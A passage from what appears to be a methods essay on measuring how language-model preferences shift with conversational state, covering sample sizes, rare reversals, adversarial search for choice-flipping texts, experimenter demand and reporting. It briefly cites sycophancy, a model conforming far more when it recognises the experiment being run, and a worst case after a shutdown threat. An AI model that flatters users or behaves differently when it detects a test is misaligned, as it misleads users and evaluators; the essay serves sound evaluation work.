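If a new state costs no more than a repeat, the table above suggests using as many states as possible. But a state may be a long conversation that someone has to write or generate, while another repeat only requires copying it and asking again. For a fixed budget, the best number of repeats per state is

*r* = (σrepeat/σstate) × √(cost of a new state/cost of a repeat)

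If preparing a state costs as much as nine repeats, this gives (1.0/0.6) × 3 = 5.

Published advice on how many times to repeat a prompt varies with the purpose. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot that runs 100 random questions 10 times each, then uses the results to calculate how many runs the full test needs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a prompt causes a failure improve little beyond 20 to 50 samples. That many samples is useful for measuring one prompt precisely, but a study of the average over many states needs far fewer repeats of each state.

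Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model always give the same answer, because this can turn variation between repeated answers to the same question into larger differences between questions. When evaluating preferences, it would greatly exaggerate small changes between states. For example, if a model chooses A 51% of the time in one state and 49% in another, at temperature zero it would choose A every time in the first state and never in the second.

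Trhlik and colleagues needed 24,500 choices to measure a full utility function over 50 outcomes in one setting, so 59 states would require about 1.4 million choices per model. Evaluators could use fewer choices by measuring all the outcomes in a few states, then using many states to test only the comparisons that matter most or seem least stable.

Costs also rise faster than precision. Messing compared 360 designs for a safety test in which judge models rate the answers. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

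### Rare states and worst cases

An average over typical states says little about rare ones. Suppose the option's mean utility is 1.0 and its shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. The option then falls below the reference option in about 5% of states, which reverses the usual preference. The chance that *n* random states include at least one of these is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If 5% of states reverse a preference, a random sample of 20 states has only a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 states, or 299 if only 1% of states reverse the preference.

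The researcher also has to distinguish real reversals from noise. With one reading per state, about 20% of states would appear to reverse the preference, because noise pushes many readings below zero. With 10 readings per state, about 7% would, which is much closer to the true 5%. The design with 200 states and one reading in each is the best of the three for estimating the mean, but it overcounts reversals unless the researcher corrects for the noise.

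Random sampling is a slow way to find very rare states. The researcher can instead search for them by writing alarming messages, combining personas with long conversations, or having another model look for texts that change the tested model's choice. A search can show that a dangerous state exists but not how often it occurs, so its results should stay separate from those of the random sample.

The worst result of a search will usually look worse than it is. If 20 states have the same effect and each is tested 10 times, the lowest of the 20 averages will still be about 0.6 below the true value by chance. This is called the *winner's curse*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects for it when software has searched for the best prompt. For a worst case, the simplest remedy is to question the model again in the selected state and report only the new answers.

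Researchers can also estimate the risk from rare inputs without finding them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled requests and measured each one's probability of producing a harmful response, even if that probability was tiny. They found that the highest probability one would expect among *n* requests approximately follows the rule

−ln *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

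where *C* and *k* come from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 states gives a 1% chance of a harmful choice, and the riskiest of 1,000 gives 5%. Then −ln *p* falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. Two more steps of the same size predict a 14% chance in the riskiest of 10,000 states and 28% in the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method should also work for choices in different states, as long as the small sample comes from the same population as the large one. A set of states that someone found by searching would not meet this condition.

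### A changed preference or a changed guess about the user

After a sad story, a model may choose the safe option only because it guesses that the user wants caution. Even a text meant only to influence the model can give it evidence about which option to choose. *BASIL* (2025) makes this point about *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users too readily. A user who disagrees with a model may have given it a good reason to change its answer. The best ways to induce a state are therefore unrelated to both the options and the person asking. For example, the model could proofread a sad passage for a third party.

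It also helps to give choices real consequences. Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose, so a choice made only to sound agreeable affected what the models did next. But a model may still pick the task it thinks the user wants done, and artificial costs may mean nothing to it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) attached costs and rewards in coins to different themes. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing one theme about 25% of the time even when a price-sensitive buyer would have chosen it less often. The researchers read this as a strong preference for the theme, but acknowledge that it isn't clear what the coins meant to the models.

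The researcher should also hide the purpose of the experiment from the model. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested models on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. When the prompt described a routine task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models hardly ever followed the group under either prompt.

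Familiar material can have a similar effect. Bose told Llama 3.3 70B the name of the experiment and instructed it to value group harmony. The model followed the group in 46% of trials with the original lines but 4% with an invented task about matching strings of symbols. It may have been repeating a result from its training data. Mood experiments that use the Iowa Gambling Task or a well-known disease problem have the same risk, so they should include new versions with the same structure.

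A model can still guess an evaluation's purpose when it is hidden, and economists have a way to measure how much such guesses could matter. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others the opposite. Across 11 standard tasks, the effect on behaviour averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour, the effect averaged 0.6.

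The same method would work on a model. Suppose the researcher adds a hint in favour of the gamble to some prompts and a hint against it to others, with these results:

| Text before the choice | Gambles when hinted against | Gambles when hinted towards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 63% |
| Sad | 41% | 49% |

At one extreme, hidden guesses favour the gamble after the sad text and oppose it after the neutral one, and the measured effect of sadness is 49 − 57 = −8 points. At the other extreme, the guesses do the reverse, and the effect is 41 − 63 = −22 points. Sadness reduces gambling in both cases, so guesses no stronger than the hints can't explain the whole effect.

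This reasoning assumes that the model's own guesses about what the researcher wants influence it less than an explicit hint does, and that it tends to follow hints rather than defy them. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for the second assumption in people. A model trained to follow instructions may respond so strongly to hints that the range includes zero, and the researcher then can't tell whether its preferences changed. The researcher can instead give the same hint after both texts. This should make the model's guesses more alike, so any remaining difference is better evidence that its preferences changed.

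### Testing many differences

Comparing 50 outcomes across every pair of five states takes 500 tests. If the state made no difference, about 25 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. To avoid pursuing these false positives, a researcher can first run a single test of whether states matter. The researcher shuffles the state labels among the answers many times and checks whether the real labels produce a larger spread between states than nearly all the shuffled ones.

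Trhlik and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction to find out which outcomes moved. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its position divided by *m*. That result and all those before it count as significant. Suppose there are five p-values: 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. Four would count without a correction, and only one would count under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01.

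The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%. This suits a search for unstable preferences, where a few false alarms do little harm. An evaluator who plans to report that a particular model has a dangerous preference should use a stricter correction or repeat the test on new data.

### How to weight the states

The weights used to average utilities across states can change the conclusion. Suppose an option has a utility of 1.0 during coding and −0.5 after a distressing conversation. With equal weights, its average is 0.25. If 90% of real use is coding and the other 10% follows distressing conversations, weighting by use gives 0.85. If the question is how the model treats people in crisis, the relevant figure is −0.5.

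Lior and colleagues weight all paraphrases equally, which is reasonable when they mean the same thing and nobody knows which one users will write. But states differ in how common they are and how much harm a bad choice could do. Weighting states by how often they occur in real use gives the best estimate of typical behaviour, but rare, dangerous states then barely affect the result.

A researcher can sample each group of states separately and then weight the groups, which allows close study of rare states without distorting the average. Distressing conversations might make up half the sample but get 10% of the weight in the average. Publishing the results for each group lets other people apply their own weights, since a hospital and a software company would probably want different ones.

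### What to report

If we tested the option from the earlier example in 60 random states, with 10 repeats in each, the main results could fit in a short table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| States used | 60 conversations drawn at random from a tutoring service in March, and 40 states found by searching |
| Mean | 1.0, with a standard error of 0.09 |
| Spread over states | Standard deviation of 0.6, after removing repeat noise |
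| Share of reversals | 3 of the 60 random states, or 5%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 14% |
| Worst case | −0.9, after a user threatened to shut the model down; measured again with new repeats |

A model whose preference never changed could have the same mean. The spread and the share of reversals show how much to trust the mean in a new state, but the wide interval around the 5% shows that 60 states are too few to measure rare reversals well. Anyone repeating the study needs the full text of the states, or at least the rule for drawing them if the conversations are private. Trhlik and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the measurement settings alongside any general claim about a model's preferences.

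Evaluators should also report refusals and undecided answers for each state. Bose found that a model's willingness to divide points between two groups depended on the experimental condition, and that adding either of two personas sharply reduced refusals. If a model refuses the riskiest gambles after a sad story, its remaining answers could make it look more willing to take risks than it is.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in moral dilemmas and reported how often they did. A forced choice would hide the effect of a state that makes a model less decided but doesn't make it favour the other option.

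### Whether only the default state matters

Someone might object that most of this is unnecessary because developers train a model to act as the Assistant, so its preferences in that default state are the ones that count. On this view, anyone who adds a persona or a sad story is responsible for the result.

Testing a narrow set of states is appropriate for some purposes. A developer who wants to know whether an update changed a model's preferences can use the same fixed prompts before and after, so that differences between states don't affect the comparison. A company that uses a model for one task, with one set of instructions and short requests, can reasonably test mainly that state, provided it limits its claims to that use.

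The objection is much weaker for a general assistant. Its state changes whenever the user writes something or the model reads an email or a web page, and developers are responsible for how their models behave in those states too. The bare question that many researchers use as a default is also unusual, since few people ask a model to choose between abstract outcomes with no task or explanation.

Testing the default state takes little effort, so an evaluator can include it and report it separately. If the result is close to the average for real use, a short test in the default state may be enough for routine checks. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, however, results in the neutral setting did not predict results in the other settings well.
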